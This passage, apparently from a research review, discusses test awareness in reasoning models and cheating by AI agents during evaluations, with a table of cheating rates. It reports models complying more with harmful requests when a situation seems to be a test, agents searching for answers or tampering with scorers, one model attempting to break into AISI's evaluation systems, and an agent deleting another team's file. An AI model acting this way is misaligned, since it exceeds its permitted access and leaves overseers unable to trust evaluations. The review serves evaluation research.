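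To test for causation, the researchers took one run for each prompt that had produced no remark, replaced a sentence in its reasoning with a remark of one kind or the other, and sampled 50 continuations. Compliance differed by 21.9 points between the two remarks they highlight, one of each kind. The paper contradicts itself about the direction of this difference. According to the results section, remarks about limits increased compliance, but according to the discussion, they increased refusals. One section may have the labels swapped. Until the paper is corrected, the experiment shows that the kind of remark matters, but not which kind makes the model more cautious.

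*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* found that models sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests when a test seems to have no real consequences. QwQ complied with 36.2% of requests presented as real, and with 56.3% after researchers pushed its activations toward test awareness.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Feng and colleagues that suppressing QwQ-32B's awareness made it more compliant. The two interventions may have acted on different thoughts: that the situation is hypothetical, and that the user is checking how the model responds. Aranguri's probabilities support this distinction. In Kimi K2.5, the probability of "The user might be testing" correlated at 0.59 with that of "This is clearly a test", but at only 0.08 with that of "This is a fictional scenario".

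Nayan and colleagues' framing experiments on 37 models are hard to interpret for the same reason, since telling a model that a request is hypothetical may suggest different behavior than telling it that a grader is watching. The rise in remarks during Olmo 3's RLVR stage is also ambiguous. Most problems in that stage test whether the model can do something, so it might have learned to suspect tests of ability more than tests of its limits, but the published counts don't separate the two.

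### Cheating on tasks

An agent with tools can do well on a test by cheating, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the program that keeps score. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried something like this on its cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

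A setup error made one task impossible to solve. The model working on it wrote a program and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage, but it set off a security alert.

Written reasoning was an unreliable guide here too. Models often cheated without reasoning about it, and sometimes they considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. When AISI asked them afterwards, they said less than half the time that what they had done was wrong.

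In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each model works through 25 scenarios, and its score is the average share of runs in which it cheats. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives further results:

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
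| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences among the models at the top of the table may be due to chance. With 25 scenarios and five repeats of each version, the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain the gap between these models and the two at the bottom.

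Some of what Gray Swan counts as cheating has little to do with tests. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is careless or ruthless, but a model could do it without any reasoning about a grader. In other scenarios, the agent can tamper with the scoring, which is closer to test-wiseness.

A low cheating rate on Gray Swan's scenarios may also understate how often a model cheats in real use. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that models can't memorize them from training data, but a model could still recognize them as tests and cheat less as a result.

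The rates also don't show which training stage is responsible. AISI found that more capable models were not consistently more likely to cheat on its tasks, and concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, matter a great deal. That fits Gray Swan's results, where models from the same company differ widely. But Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon may differ in their pretraining text, example answers and reinforcement learning all at once, and Google has not released the checkpoints that researchers could use to separate these causes.
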